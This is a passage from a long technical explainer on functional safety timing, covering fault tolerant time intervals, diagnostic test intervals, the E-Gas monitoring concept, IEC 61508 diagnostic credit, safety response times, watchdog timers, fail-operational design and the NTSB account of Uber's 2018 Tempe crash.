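If these were all the credible situations, the FTTI would be 0.62 seconds. The average of the four is 1.09 seconds, and a safety mechanism built to that figure would be too slow in three of them. The situation in the last row is common, since drivers often wander within their lane.

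The last row also shows why someone has to decide which starting positions are credible. A car that already has a tyre on the line has no time by this measure, so no mechanism could be quick enough. The engineers would have to exclude that starting position or choose another end point, such as contact with a vehicle in the next lane. If that vehicle is the same width and drives in the middle of its own lane, the time in the second row rises from 1.02 to 1.40 seconds. But that vehicle may also be close to the line, which would remove the extra time, so the line is the safer end point for a motorway with traffic.

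A safety mechanism can act within the 0.62 seconds and still not stop the car from crossing the line. Suppose it detects the fault and switches the motor off 0.4 seconds after the fault occurs. The wheels straighten, but the car is already moving towards the line at 0.9 metres per second and has 0.24 metres left. It crosses the line at 0.67 seconds, only 0.05 seconds later than it would have with no safety mechanism. Switching off the motor is a safe state only if the driver or another system then steers the car back. The reactor had the same problem while its quench liquid took effect.

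### Agreeing on where the danger starts

The truck industry has particular difficulty with the end point, because many companies develop and assemble the electronics of one truck. Jones, Awowede and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Risk Tolerances and Simple Kinematics to Quantify Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, report that subjective views of unreasonable risk and of the onset of a hazardous event often prevent these companies from agreeing on it. They propose a risk threshold in metres, defined as the distance that the truck may acceptably travel because of the malfunction.

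The method begins with a malfunction and a hazardous event from the hazard analysis. Engineers design a whole-vehicle experiment that simulates the hazard, set the risk threshold, and use the equations of motion to convert the distance into a time. Jones and colleagues apply the method to unintended acceleration, unintended motion, unintended direction and increased stopping distance. To simplify the problem, they consider only movement along the truck's length, so the method as illustrated would not cover the drift out of a lane.

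Two invented cases show how a distance threshold converts to an FTTI. In the first, a truck standing at a crossing starts accelerating by itself at 1 metre per second squared. With a threshold of 0.5 metres, the FTTI is √(2 × 0.5 ÷ 1), or 1 second. If another company would accept 1 metre, twice the distance, the FTTI rises by only 41%, to 1.41 seconds. In the second case, a truck travelling at 25 metres per second brakes late because of a fault. Each second of delay adds 25 metres to its stopping distance, so the FTTI is 0.2 seconds for a threshold of 5 metres and 0.4 seconds for 10 metres. A truck hardly changes speed in so short a time, and the paper gives this predictable velocity as one reason the method suits commercial trucks.

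Choosing the threshold still takes judgement. The equations cannot show whether half a metre is acceptable, and the answer would differ between an empty yard and a queue of pedestrians in front of the bumper. But the companies are now disagreeing about a distance, which they can picture and measure, instead of about "onset", which they cannot measure.

A later paper, *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024), addresses the same weakness for more complicated traffic. It says that common industry practice can record the time of the fault definitively but still relies on subjective judgement for the time of the hazardous event. The paper replaces that judgement with the Streetscope Collision Hazard Measure, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the distance, relative speed and acceleration of the vehicles with conditions such as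 traffic patterns, visibility and the state of the road.

The paper adds a catalogue of driving situations and descriptions of possible effects, such as a side collision, hitting a pedestrian or striking a stationary object. For each combination of malfunction, hazard, situation and effect, people choose the score at which the hazardous event begins. Engineers then inject the fault, measure how long the score takes to pass that threshold, and take the shortest time for each hazard as its FTTI. Jones and colleagues tried this on dash camera recordings from test vehicles and on simulation data, and they report that the measurement is robust.

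With a robust measurement, two teams using the same threshold should get nearly the same time from the same recording, which is an improvement on two engineers watching a video and each picking a different frame. The measurement does not determine whether 60 or 75 is the right threshold for a pedestrian. People still have to choose thresholds for a large set of combinations, so the subjectivity has moved from the end of each test to the start of the project. That is probably better, because they write down their choices before anyone knows whether the hardware will pass.

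### The engine that must not accelerate by itself

E-Gas is one of the best-known designs built around such a deadline. In a car with an electronic accelerator, the pedal has no mechanical link to the engine. Sensors read its position and a controller sets the torque, so a fault in the controller could make the car accelerate without the driver's input. A working group in VDA, the German car industry's association, drew up E-Gas as a shared monitoring concept for engine controllers to prevent this.

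*E-GAS Monitoring Concept 의 ISO 26262*, a Korean blog post (멘토_, 2022), summarises the hazard analysis for the E-GAS monitoring concept. The working group considered unintended and missing acceleration, and unintended and missing deceleration. It gave unintended acceleration an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) of B. These levels run from A to D, with D the strictest, and depend on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and whether the people involved can control it. The other three hazards were rated QM, which means ordinary quality management is enough. The concept therefore concentrates on excess torque. It requires the controller to check that acceleration or torque stays within permissible limits and, after a fault, to bring the car to a controllable, safe state within a defined fault tolerance time.

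*EGAS Architecture Concept*, another post by the engineer who gave the speedometer example, describes the three levels on which the checking takes place. Level 1 is the software that runs the engine. Level 2 monitors the inputs, outputs and operation of Level 1 and intervenes if they do not fit together. Level 3 checks the controller hardware that Levels 1 and 2 depend on, using an independent monitoring module that sends the controller questions and compares the answers. Level 3 can trigger a reaction without the controller's help, since a controller that has failed might also fail to shut itself down. The guidelines call for monitoring that depends as little as possible on the driver's reaction, and they permit stopping the engine only when no other controllable reaction is possible.

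The fault tolerance time depends on the car, so a design that is quick enough in one model may be too slow in another. If a car is waiting one metre from a pedestrian crossing when the controller suddenly demands torque, and the engine accelerates it at 3 metres per second squared, it reaches the crossing in 0.82 seconds. A car with a stronger motor that accelerates at 6 metres per second squared gets there in 0.58 seconds. A monitor with a handling time of 0.7 seconds would protect people in front of the weaker car only. Texas Instruments (2023) recommends E-Gas as a well-trusted architecture that engineers may use outside engine management, provided that it fits the new application's time constraints, among other conditions. E-Gas is still widely used, and AUTOSAR, the partnership that standardises software for vehicle controllers, gives it a separate section in its overview of functional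 safety measures.

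## Detecting the fault in time

In the worst of the steering cases, the car had 0.62 seconds before it crossed the lane marking. Some of that time passes before the electronics detect the fault, and how much depends largely on how often they check for one. The time between two automatic checks is the diagnostic test interval, and a fault that occurs just after one check goes undetected until the next.

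The checks have to cover the safety function as well as the machine. A stuck sensor can keep giving a plausible reading, as the level gauge at Buncefield did, and a frozen controller cannot raise an alarm about itself. Engineers therefore need a detection time for faults in the safety function too.

### From the fault to the alarm

Three delays add up to the longest time that a periodic check can take:

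worst-case detection time = diagnostic test interval + test duration + confirmation time

The test duration counts because the result comes only at the end of the test. Confirmation time is the time needed to take further readings, which must agree before the system reacts because electrical noise can spoil a single reading.

Suppose that every 100 milliseconds a steering controller compares the torque it ordered from the motor with the torque the motor delivers. Each test takes 10 milliseconds, and the controller reacts after three failed tests in a row. If the motor goes wrong just after a test, the next three tests start 100, 200 and 300 milliseconds later, and the last ends at 310. The formula gives the same result, 100 + 10 + 200 = 310. A fault at a random moment waits half an interval on average for the first test, so the average total is 260 milliseconds, but the design has to allow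 for 310.

The designer could instead repeat a failed test after 20 milliseconds, without waiting for the next regular one. The sum then falls to 100 + 10 + 40, or 150 milliseconds. In the worst steering case, if the motor switches off as soon as the controller detects the fault, the car drifts across the line after 1.16 seconds instead of 0.74. Detecting the fault 0.16 seconds sooner leaves about 0.4 seconds more to steer the car back, because the car's sideways speed builds up for as long as the fault lasts.

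Analog Devices describes ISO 26262's fault detection time interval as similar to the diagnostic test interval. That is fair for a quick test that triggers a reaction on its first result, but in the steering example, counting only the test interval would leave out 210 of the 310 milliseconds. Any monitor that works at intervals has the same three delays, including one that reads an AI agent's log every hour.

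A watchdog timer doesn't need a test of this kind. The controller has to reset the timer regularly, and if a reset doesn't arrive in time, the timer puts the system in a safe state. Analog Devices makes an output chip that cuts its current to zero when the controller stops communicating with it regularly. For safety work, one of the company's engineers wants a watchdog that also reacts when a reset comes too early, because a program that finishes too soon may have skipped part of its job.

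### When the standard gives credit for a test

A test makes a machine safer only if a failed test triggers a response. If the system responds by shutting the machine down, a dangerous failure becomes a safe one, and IEC 61508 lets the designer count it as safe when working out the SIL. The standard allows this only under certain time conditions, which are strictest for a single channel (one chain of sensor, logic and actuator with no backup) that has to act often.

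Engineers call each occasion on which a safety function has to act a demand. *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a university text by Lundteigen, classes functions with fewer than one demand a year as low-demand, those with one or more as high-demand, and those that run as part of normal operation as continuous. *Determination of Safety Requirements for Safety-Related Protection and Control Systems*, an HSE paper (Brown, 2000), describes an example of continuous mode, a control loop that has to keep a temperature below a limit at all times.

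A single channel in high-demand mode earns the credit if it meets either of two conditions:

- The diagnostic test interval plus the time to reach a safe state is less than the process safety time.
- The tests run at least 100 times as often as the demands.

A hypothetical press shows the difference. A light curtain, a row of beams in front of the press, stops it when a hand breaks a beam. The curtain is 0.8 metres from the tool, so a hand moving at 1.6 metres per second reaches the tool in 0.5 seconds. The press takes 0.3 seconds to stop, so to meet the first condition the curtain has to test itself more often than every 0.2 seconds. Then, even if the curtain fails just as a hand passes through it, the test finds the failure early enough for the press to stop in time.

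If workers reach in once every 5 minutes, the second condition allows a test interval of 3 seconds, fifteen times as long as the first allows. A worker could then reach into the press while the curtain was dead and before the next test found the fault, but that would seldom happen. If workers reach in every 10 seconds, the second condition requires a test every 0.1 seconds, which is stricter than the first.

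The first condition covers only the test interval and the reaction time, so a designer has to add any time needed to confirm a fault. If the press stops only after three failed tests in a row, and each test takes 0.01 seconds, the interval between tests has to be about 0.06 seconds to stay within the 0.2-second limit.

The figure of 100 is a convention, and a simple model shows what it achieves. If demands come at random, the share of faults that a test finds before the next demand is

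share found in time = (1 − e^−x) ÷ x

where x is the average number of demands in one test interval.

| Tests per demand | Share of faults found before the next demand |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% |
| 10 | 95.2% |
| 2 | 78.7% |
| 1 | 63.2% |

According to *Properly Assessing Diagnostic Credit in Safety Instrumented Functions*, a white paper from the certification company exida, the 2010 edition gives full credit at 100 tests per demand, provided that the function shuts down automatically when a test fails. Below that ratio, this route gives no credit. William Goble of exida objects to such an abrupt cut-off. His *High Demand Diagnostic Credit* reports that his colleague J. Bukowski derived a credit of 78% for tests that run only twice as often as demands, which agrees with the table. A designer whose tests run 90 times per demand therefore gets no credit for tests that provide almost the full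 benefit. The fixed ratio is quick for anyone to check, however. For one demand a week, exida's *The Meaning of Diagnostic Test Interval* calculates that a test must run at least every 1.68 hours.

Neither the ratio nor the model works if the fault is dangerous by itself. A steering motor that pulls to one side needs no further event to cause harm, so there is no later demand before which a test could find the fault. A note in the final draft of the first edition, IEC (1999), rules out the 100-to-1 route for such cases. That leaves only the comparison with the process safety time, and carmakers make the same comparison using the FTTI.

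### How the wording changed

The 1999 draft required the comparison with process safety time for any single channel in high-demand or continuous mode if the safety function depended entirely on that channel. Under a note in the draft, a designer could treat the channel as low-demand if tests outnumbered demands by more than 100 to 1. For low-demand functions, the test interval only had to be short enough for the function to meet its target probability of failure.

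The second edition, as quoted by Analog Devices, keeps the first condition in nearly the same words, and exida gives the ratio as 100 or more. The timing of tests now affects two calculations, which IEC (2010) puts under separate headings. One sets the highest SIL that can be claimed for a given arrangement of channels, and the other estimates how often random hardware failures will disable the function.

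The 1999 draft also defined process safety time in the same clause and ended it at the hazardous event, as IEC 61511 does now. Brown gives the same definition. The draft's wording probably explains why the EEMUA glossary cites IEC 61508 part 2 for the later endpoint.

The draft third edition, IEC (2025), lists the planned requirements for diagnostic functions among its significant changes but lists no change to either time condition. IEC can still revise the text before publication.

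### Why a second channel buys time

Suppose the press has two light curtains, each with its own logic and its own valve to stop the press. If one curtain fails, a hand that comes through still breaks the beams of the other. The test then has to find the failure before the second curtain also fails, which is likely to be years away, instead of before the hand reaches the tool.

If each channel fails dangerously once in 100 years, a daily test and an 8-hour repair leave the press on one channel for at most 32 hours. The chance that the other channel fails in that time is about 1 in 27,000. The daily test interval is more than 400,000 times as long as the 0.2 seconds that a single channel needed. Analog Devices reports that the European recommendations for machinery still require a test at least once a month for SIL 3 and once a year for SIL 2.

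The 2010 edition drops the comparison with process safety time. As exida quotes the new condition, designers may take credit for a test if its interval plus the repair time is less than the mean time to restoration in their calculation. Exida argues that this is always true, because restoration time by definition includes detection, repair and other steps. That holds for the real restoration time, but the clause refers to the figure in the calculation. An engineer who assumes 8 hours in the calculation but tests once a day fails the condition, so checking it can reveal a mistake.

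The calculation also requires that the two channels fail independently. If both curtains share a power supply or run the same faulty software, one event can disable both, and the 1 in 27,000 figure no longer holds. At Buncefield, three alarms depended on one gauge. The draft third edition would add an annex of requirements on such common cause failures.

### Faults that wait for another fault

The missing padlock at Buncefield did no harm until the gauge stuck. Engineers call a fault like this latent, meaning that it is harmless alone but disables a protection that somebody may need later. The glossary in Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* defines a latent fault under the standard as one that no safety mechanism detects and no driver perceives within a set period, the multiple-point fault detection interval. That is the time available to find the fault before it can combine with another.

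If a car's steering monitor breaks and always reports a healthy motor, the car still steers normally, so the driver has no reason to visit a garage. The 0.62 seconds do not start, because nothing is pulling the car out of its lane. They start if the motor fails too, and by then no monitor is working to detect the failure.

The deadline for finding the broken monitor therefore depends on how likely the second fault is, and engineers count it in hours or trips. Many cars test their protection at the start of each trip. If trips last an hour, a monitor that breaks at a random moment stays broken for an average of half an hour of running time before the next test. Without any test, it would stay broken for the rest of the car's life, an average of 2,500 hours if the car runs for about 5,000 hours in total, as Analog Devices estimates. Testing at the start of each trip makes the motor about 5,000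 times less likely to fail while the monitor is broken.

Plants have no such moment. The Analog Devices engineer says an industrial safety system might run for 20 or 30 years without being switched off. Its designers have to build tests that work while the plant runs, or schedule shutdowns for testing.

Automatic checks can themselves fail in this way. Analog Devices' *Diagnostics on your Diagnostics* describes a safety function whose tests catch 99% of dangerous failures. If the tests stop working and nobody notices, a failure that disables the function without warning becomes up to 99 times more likely. The second edition of IEC 61508 requires the maker to state how often the diagnostics fail, but the article finds no rule in part 2 for testing them. The machinery standard IEC 62061 is stricter, requiring the diagnostics either to be as dependable as the safety function itself or to be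 tested every two years if the whole system is tested manually every ten.

### What the tests do not cover

Diagnostic coverage is the proportion of an element's failures that its safety mechanisms detect or control, weighted by how often each failure occurs. ISO 26262 sets targets for similar measures across whole designs. For faults that can violate a safety goal directly, Semiconductor Engineering gives the targets as 90% for ASIL B, 97% for ASIL C and 99% for ASIL D. For latent faults, which need a second fault to do harm, the targets are 60%, 80% and 90%.

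With 90% coverage, the time budget applies to nine failures in ten. Suppose the curtain on the single-channel press fails dangerously once in 10 years, and its tests catch 90% of those failures within 0.2 seconds. The other failures happen once in 100 years on average. No automatic test finds them, so they last until the next proof test, a manual test that usually takes the safety system out of use. If the proof test is yearly, they last six months on average, and the workers on this press reach in every 5 minutes. In a factory with 100 such presses, about one hand a year would reach a moving tool.

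The average over all failures, about 18 days, describes neither the failures that the tests find in a fraction of a second nor those that last for months. A supplier who advertises a detection time of 0.2 seconds should therefore state the coverage next to it, and the buyer should ask which failures the tests miss. If a test catches broken wires but not dirty lenses, coverage in a dusty workshop could be much lower than the data sheet shows.

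High coverage still lets designers claim a higher SIL. According to Analog Devices, as the share of failures that are harmless or detected rises from 60% to 99%, the highest claim allowed for a single channel rises from no SIL to SIL 3, provided that the channel meets the standard's other requirements. The two time conditions prevent designers from earning that claim with tests that are too slow, because a fault that a test finds after the accident does not count as covered.

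### Speed against false alarms

Confirmation takes time, but without it many systems would be unusable. Suppose that one reading in 1,000 is wrong and the system takes 10 readings a second. If every bad reading stopped the machine, it would stop 36 times an hour for no reason, and workers would soon look for a way to switch the system off. If the system waits for three bad readings in a row, false stops fall to one in about three years of running, and detection takes 0.2 seconds longer. This works only if the errors are independent. If a reflection distorts a sensor's readings for a whole second, ten readings in a row will be wrong in the same way.

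Uber's test cars had a longer delay for the same reason, and in March 2018 one of them killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The car, a Volvo with Uber's automated driving system, was travelling at 70 km/h at night when the woman pushed her bicycle across the road at a place with no crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Event |
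|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Radar first detects the woman, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | 72 km/h | The classification switches between unknown object, vehicle and bicycle, and no predicted path crosses the car's |
| 1.5 | 70 km/h | The system sees an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 70 km/h | The system predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second |
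| 0.2 | 65 km/h | The suppression ends, an alert sounds, and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 63 km/h | The operator takes the steering wheel |

For 4.4 seconds the system tracked the woman without treating her as a danger. The designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded the record of her earlier positions and had to start predicting her path again. This had a similar effect to a confirmation rule that restarts its count whenever two readings disagree.

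Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and allowed it to increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car needed about 42 metres to stop within those limits, so it had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact. At that point the system still predicted that the "bicycle" would continue along the next lane.

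When the system did recognise the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber told the NTSB that it feared false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The fear was reasonable, because other vehicles had run into the back of Uber's test cars 25 times in the previous 18 months or so while the cars drove themselves. Whatever caused those collisions, braking hard for no reason would make more of them likely. But the system did not alert the operator when the suppression began, and she was looking down towards her phone. After the second passed, the system still did not brake hard, because it was designed to do so only if that could prevent the collision altogether.

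Tempe police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 times the acceleration of gravity on that road. If it had braked that hard starting 1.2 seconds before impact, with 0.2 seconds for the braking force to build up, it would have hit the woman at roughly 23 km/h instead of 63. She might also have had time to get further across the road.

Nothing in the car had broken, and the system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so even perfect diagnostic coverage would have made no difference. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors.

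The Volvo had its own collision warning and emergency braking, which handled the trade-off in stages. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact, when a false alarm would only cause an unnecessary beep, and braked at 1.4 seconds. It avoided the collision in 17 variations and hit her at under 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo ran these simulations itself and assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse. Still, it would have started to brake only 0.2 seconds before Uber's system recognised the emergency, which suggests that Uber lost much of the benefit by suppressing its response for a second and limiting the braking.

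Uber's system switched off Volvo's system whenever Uber's was driving. Both companies told the NTSB that the two were incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize commands from two sources. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changes, and to brake up to the software's limit even when it cannot avoid the collision.

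## Reacting in time and reaching a safe state

Uber's car spent most of the last 1.2 seconds before the crash in a delay that its designers had programmed. Few process plants have a delay like that. After a plant's sensor detects a danger, most of the remaining time usually goes to moving a mechanical part, such as a valve.

### Ten seconds for a sensor, a controller and a valve

Kenexis's standard specification calls for a safety function to act within 10 seconds, allowing 1 second for the sensor, 1 second for the logic and 8 seconds for the valve. A modern sensor or safety controller typically runs through its program in 0.1 to 0.3 seconds, much less than the time allowed. A valve takes roughly one second to close per inch (2.5 cm) of diameter, so a 6-inch valve needs about 6 seconds.

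Faster electronics would therefore save little time. If the sensor and the controller each took 0.1 seconds instead of 1, the total would fall from 10 seconds to 8.2. A valve that moved twice as fast would cut the total to 6 seconds, but a valve that shuts quickly on a long pipeline full of liquid can cause a pressure surge that damages the pipe.

Large valves take longer to close than the standard specification allows. A 30-inch valve may need 30 seconds, which raises the total response time to 1 + 1 + 30 = 32 seconds. Kenexis would record the exception on the valve's data sheet after an engineer confirms that the process allows 32 seconds.

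The reactor that lost its cooling shows why that check matters. When its temperature rose steadily, the controller and valve had 6 minutes to respond, enough even for the 30-inch valve. When the reaction sped up as it got hotter, they had about 12 seconds. The standard response takes 9 seconds, 1 for the controller and 8 for the valve, which would leave about 3 seconds to spare. A 12-inch valve would miss the deadline by about 1 second, and the 30-inch valve by about 19.

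### How much margin to leave

These figures describe equipment in good condition, and valves and sensors slow down with use. Many engineers allow for this with a rule of thumb that a safety function should respond within half the process safety time. IEC 61511 does not require it. Ed Marszal of Kenexis thinks some people borrowed it from the Nyquist sampling theorem, which gives how often a signal must be measured to reproduce it. That theorem has no bearing on how fast a valve should close, and Marszal says the function only has to respond in less than the time available.

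*Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022; SIF stands for safety instrumented function), a briefing note for a functional safety interest group, gives a better justification for a margin. Seals swell, deposits make valves stick, and dirt on a sensor delays its reading. The margin is how much a function can slow down and still respond in time. It has to last for the mission time, the years until the plant replaces the equipment or restores it to its original condition. Dearden counts the available time from the trip point, which is also where the proposed maximum equipment response time starts.

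On this reading, the half rule lets the response time double. Over a ten-year mission time, it can therefore slow by about 7% a year if the slowing compounds, or by 10% of the original time a year if it is linear. The table gives the compound yearly slowing that different margins allow, according to Dearden.

| Response time when new, as a share of the available time | 5-year mission | 10-year mission | 20-year mission |
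|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14% | 6.9% | 3.5% |
| 75% | 5.8% | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| 90% | 2.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |

A 50% margin can therefore be generous for a valve overhauled every five years but thin for one left alone for twenty. Dearden calls the rule "somewhat arbitrary" for this reason and because it ignores the type of equipment. A vibrating level sensor that cuts power to a pump will hardly slow, whereas a valve in a dirty liquid might slow noticeably.

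His alternative estimates the slowing of each part separately:

response time at the end of the mission = response time when new × e^(G × M ÷ 100)

Here G is the expected slowing in per cent a year and M is the mission time in years. Dearden suggests a G of 0.5% for parts not expected to slow significantly, such as logic and electrical switches, 2% for sensors and valves in clean service, and 7% for parts that may clog or corrode if nobody has experience with them. The results for the sensor, logic and valve must add up to less than the available time minus any delay caused by a slightly inaccurate trip setting.

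Suppose a process takes 15 seconds to go from the trip point to the hazardous event, and an inaccurate trip setting could use up one of those seconds. That leaves the safety function 14 seconds to respond. The example starts with Kenexis's standard figures for the function.

| Part | When new | Clean service, 10 years | Valve that may clog, 10 years | Same valve, overhauled after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
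| Sensor | 1.00 s | 1.22 s | 1.22 s | 1.22 s |
| Logic | 1.00 s | 1.05 s | 1.05 s | 1.05 s |
| Valve | 8.00 s | 9.77 s | 16.11 s | 11.35 s |
| Total | 10.0 s | 12.0 s | 18.4 s | 13.6 s |

The half rule would reject this design in every case, because 10 seconds is more than half of 15. Dearden's method accepts it in clean service and, if the plant overhauls the valve every five years, in service that may clog the valve. The half rule can also accept a design that is too slow. If the process allowed 20 seconds, the rule would accept this design even if the plant left the clogging valve in place for twenty years, by which time the valve alone would take 32 seconds.

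The method's weakness is G, which is often a guess, and Dearden admits that the approach is not an exact science. His default for unfamiliar conditions, 7% a year, doubles the response time over ten years, so the method gives the same result there as the half rule. He calls 7% "disconcertingly high" because a function that slowed that much would raise doubts about its design.

To replace the guess with measurements, Dearden proposes timing the equipment more often at first, for example after 3, 6 and 12 months. If the valve took 8.0 seconds when new and takes 8.4 a year later, it is slowing by 4.9% a year. In the example, the whole function becomes too slow once the valve takes more than 11.7 seconds, which at that rate happens in a little under eight years. A test that only confirms that the valve closes would not reveal the slowing.

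Neither rule protects against a wrong estimate of the available time. For the reactor, the calculation assumed a steady temperature rise and gave 10 minutes, so half of that would allow a 5-minute response. When the reaction accelerated, the vessel lasted only 4.2 minutes.

### Messages that arrive late

The sensor, controller and actuator often exchange signals as messages over a network, and each message takes time. *Compendium Part B* (2016), a Siemens manual for safety controllers, divides a signal's path into up to five stages: sending it from the sensor to the controller, processing it there, sometimes sending it to a second controller and processing it again, and sending it to the actuator. Like the Analog Devices engineer, Siemens requires the sum to use each stage's maximum time. Several stages can easily run late together, since one overloaded network delays every message that crosses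 it.

A network on its own may have no maximum delay, because a message can get lost. A watchdog timer in the receiving device sets a limit. If messages stop because the controller has crashed or somebody has pulled out a cable, the timer can cut the power to a motor. Either the next message arrives within the watchdog time or the device goes to a safe state, so the engineer can count the watchdog time as a guaranteed limit when adding up the delays.

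The manual page ABB's *Safety function response time* works through such a sum for one of the company's safety controllers, in milliseconds:

14.5 + 10 + 6 + 10 + 8 + 10 = 58.5

The first five terms are the worst-case times for the input module, the transfer to the controller, the safety program, the transfer to the output module and the output module itself. The last term allows for a fault. Each transfer should take no more than 10 milliseconds, but its watchdog waits for 20, so a lost message can delay the reaction by another 10. ABB adds this extra time only once, because it assumes only one fault occurs at a time.

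If the signals also have to cross an industrial network called PROFINET, the total rises from 58.5 to 73.5 milliseconds. A hand moving at 1.6 metres per second covers about 9 centimetres in the shorter time and 12 in the longer, so the designer would have to place the press's light curtain 2 or 3 centimetres further out.

Setting the watchdog time involves the same compromise between speed and false alarms as confirming a fault. The OPC Foundation, which publishes a standard for communication between industrial devices, warns that too short a time can cause spurious trips. It sets the minimum at the sum of the worst-case delays for the request, the reply and the processing at both ends. ABB recommends recording the installation's response times and setting the watchdog about 30% above the longest. Measurement alone cannot establish a worst case, but it is acceptable here because a message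 that takes too long triggers the watchdog, so underestimating the delays leads to unnecessary stops instead of a late response.

Designers can also let a system ignore a few lost messages. The formula in Schneider Electric's *Safety Response Time for SLCv2* shows what this costs:

response time = 2 × processing time + 2 × message time × (tolerated losses + 1)

With 10 milliseconds for processing and 20 for messages, the response time is 60 milliseconds if the system tolerates no losses, 100 if it tolerates one and 140 if it tolerates two. These figures cover only the electronics, so the sensor's delay and the time the machine takes to stop must be added.

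A watchdog of this kind detects when a controller stops sending commands, but not when it keeps sending wrong commands on time. The question-and-answer check in E-Gas covers that case.

### When stopping is dangerous

Cutting the power when messages stop is safe only if the machine is safe without power. PLCnext's help page *Safety Function Response Time (SFRT)* lists standstill, a motor axis without torque and a limited speed as possible safe states, and leaves the choice to each machine's risk analysis. A motor that holds up a load is dangerous without torque, unless a brake engages when the power fails.

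In a car, the safe state also depends on the surroundings. If a faulty power steering motor is switched off, the driver can still turn the wheel, though it is heavier. If the car drives itself and nobody is watching the road, the same reaction leaves it with no steering. *Sicherheitsanalysen von Fail-Operational-Systemen für einen Nachweis nach ISO 26262* (Schmid, 2021), a doctoral thesis at the University of Stuttgart, makes this point about highly automated driving, where a system that merely goes silent after a fault has not reached a safe state. An aircraft in flight has even farther to go before it can stop, so aviation rules limit how far a twin-engined airliner may fly from a suitable airport, measured in flying time on one engine.

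Engineers use several terms for what a system does after a fault, often without defining them. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes these terms by whether the system is still safe, whether it still does its job, and how well.

| After the fault, the system is | Is it still safe? | Does it still do its job? |
|---|---|---|
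| Fail-operational | Yes | Yes, with at least normal performance |
| Fail-degraded | Yes | Yes, with reduced performance |
| Fail-safe | Yes | No, it moves to a defined condition |
| Fail-unsafe | No | Irrelevant |

The terms apply to a particular combination of faults in a particular system, and a component can have a different label from the system it belongs to. In an example from Stolte and colleagues, two electric motors steer a car, with no mechanical link to a steering wheel. Each motor is fail-safe because it stops producing torque when it develops a fault. If the other motor can supply all the torque the car needs, the steering is fail-operational. If it can supply only part of that torque, but enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded. If the car had only one motor, the steering would be fail-unsafe even though the motor is fail-safe.

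A self-driving car might respond to a serious fault by pulling over or stopping. Standards for automated driving call the result a minimal risk condition, which a vehicle reaches to lower the risk of a crash when it cannot finish its trip. Stolte and colleagues point out that this condition is not necessarily safe, because the remaining risk may still be unacceptable. For example, a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway at night has reduced the danger from its faulty steering, but the traffic behind it may not stop in time. Cutting off an AI agent halfway through a task may similarly leave things in an unsafe state.

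According to ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, protective equipment for machines has so far followed the "dogma of stopping as quickly as possible" after a fault. Unwanted stops tempt workers to tamper with the protection, and ZVEI describes conditions under which a machine may keep running for a limited time with a fault. Phoenix Contact, which makes industrial controllers, compares this to a run-flat tyre, which lets a driver continue at reduced speed to the next repair shop. However, a flat tyre is easy to notice, whereas a worker may not know that one of two light curtains has failed. The worker therefore has to be told about the fault, and the machine has to enforce the time limit itself.

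### Emergency operation

For vehicles, ISO 26262 provides for such an interim with emergency operation, the limited mode between the reaction to a fault and the safe state. Its limit is the emergency operation tolerant time interval, the longest time the vehicle can stay in this mode without unreasonable risk. The standard's guidelines, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (ISO, 2018), cover this limit and the FTTI in the same section. The two limits apply in sequence, so the vehicle has to start emergency operation before the FTTI ends and then reach a safe state before the emergency operation limit ends.

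The steering fault on the motorway illustrates both. Suppose the car drives itself at 108 km/h and has a smaller backup steering motor. The FTTI is 0.62 seconds, as in the worst of the earlier cases, and the backup motor overheats after 10 minutes of continuous use. The next exit is 8 kilometres away.

| Time after the fault | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The main motor starts to pull the car towards the lane marking |
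| 0.15 s | The controller detects the fault |
| 0.25 s | The controller has switched off the main motor, and the backup motor steers; emergency operation begins |
| 0.62 s | The FTTI ends |
| 10 s | The car has slowed to 80 km/h |
| 6 min | The car leaves the motorway and parks; emergency operation ends |
| 10 min | The tolerated time for emergency operation ends |

When the backup motor takes over, the car is 0.35 metres from the line and moving towards it at 0.6 metres per second. If the motor can accelerate the car back at 2 metres per second squared, the car moves another 0.09 metres towards the line before turning away. Without the backup, it would cross the line in about 0.6 seconds.

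If the next exit were 20 kilometres away, the drive would take about 15 minutes, longer than the limit allows. The car would have to stop on the hard shoulder, which is more dangerous than a car park but better than losing its steering at speed. When the fault occurs, the car therefore needs to calculate how far it can go and choose where to stop, rather than wait until the motor is hot.

Besides overheating, emergency operation needs a time limit because the car has lost its redundancy, and a second fault would leave it without steering. Suppose the main motor and the backup each fail once in 100,000 hours of driving, independently. Of a million cars that each run for 5,000 hours, about 50,000 would lose the main motor. If all of them drove on for 10 minutes, there would be about one chance in twelve that even one car lost its backup motor in that time. If they drove on for 100 hours, about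 50 would lose it. A warning light that drivers can ignore for weeks doesn't limit how long they drive on the backup.

Texas Instruments (2020) lists the duration of the emergency function, the permitted loss of performance and the warning to the driver among the main questions for designers of brakes that must work after a first fault. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) sets similar limits for a self-driving car. Its fallback channel may run only for a limited time with limited functions, and the car must slow down once the fallback takes over. The logic that chooses between the main and fallback channels must select the working one within the FTTI and meet ASIL D, because a mistake would put the faulty channel in control of the car.

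### Vehicles that keep going after a fault

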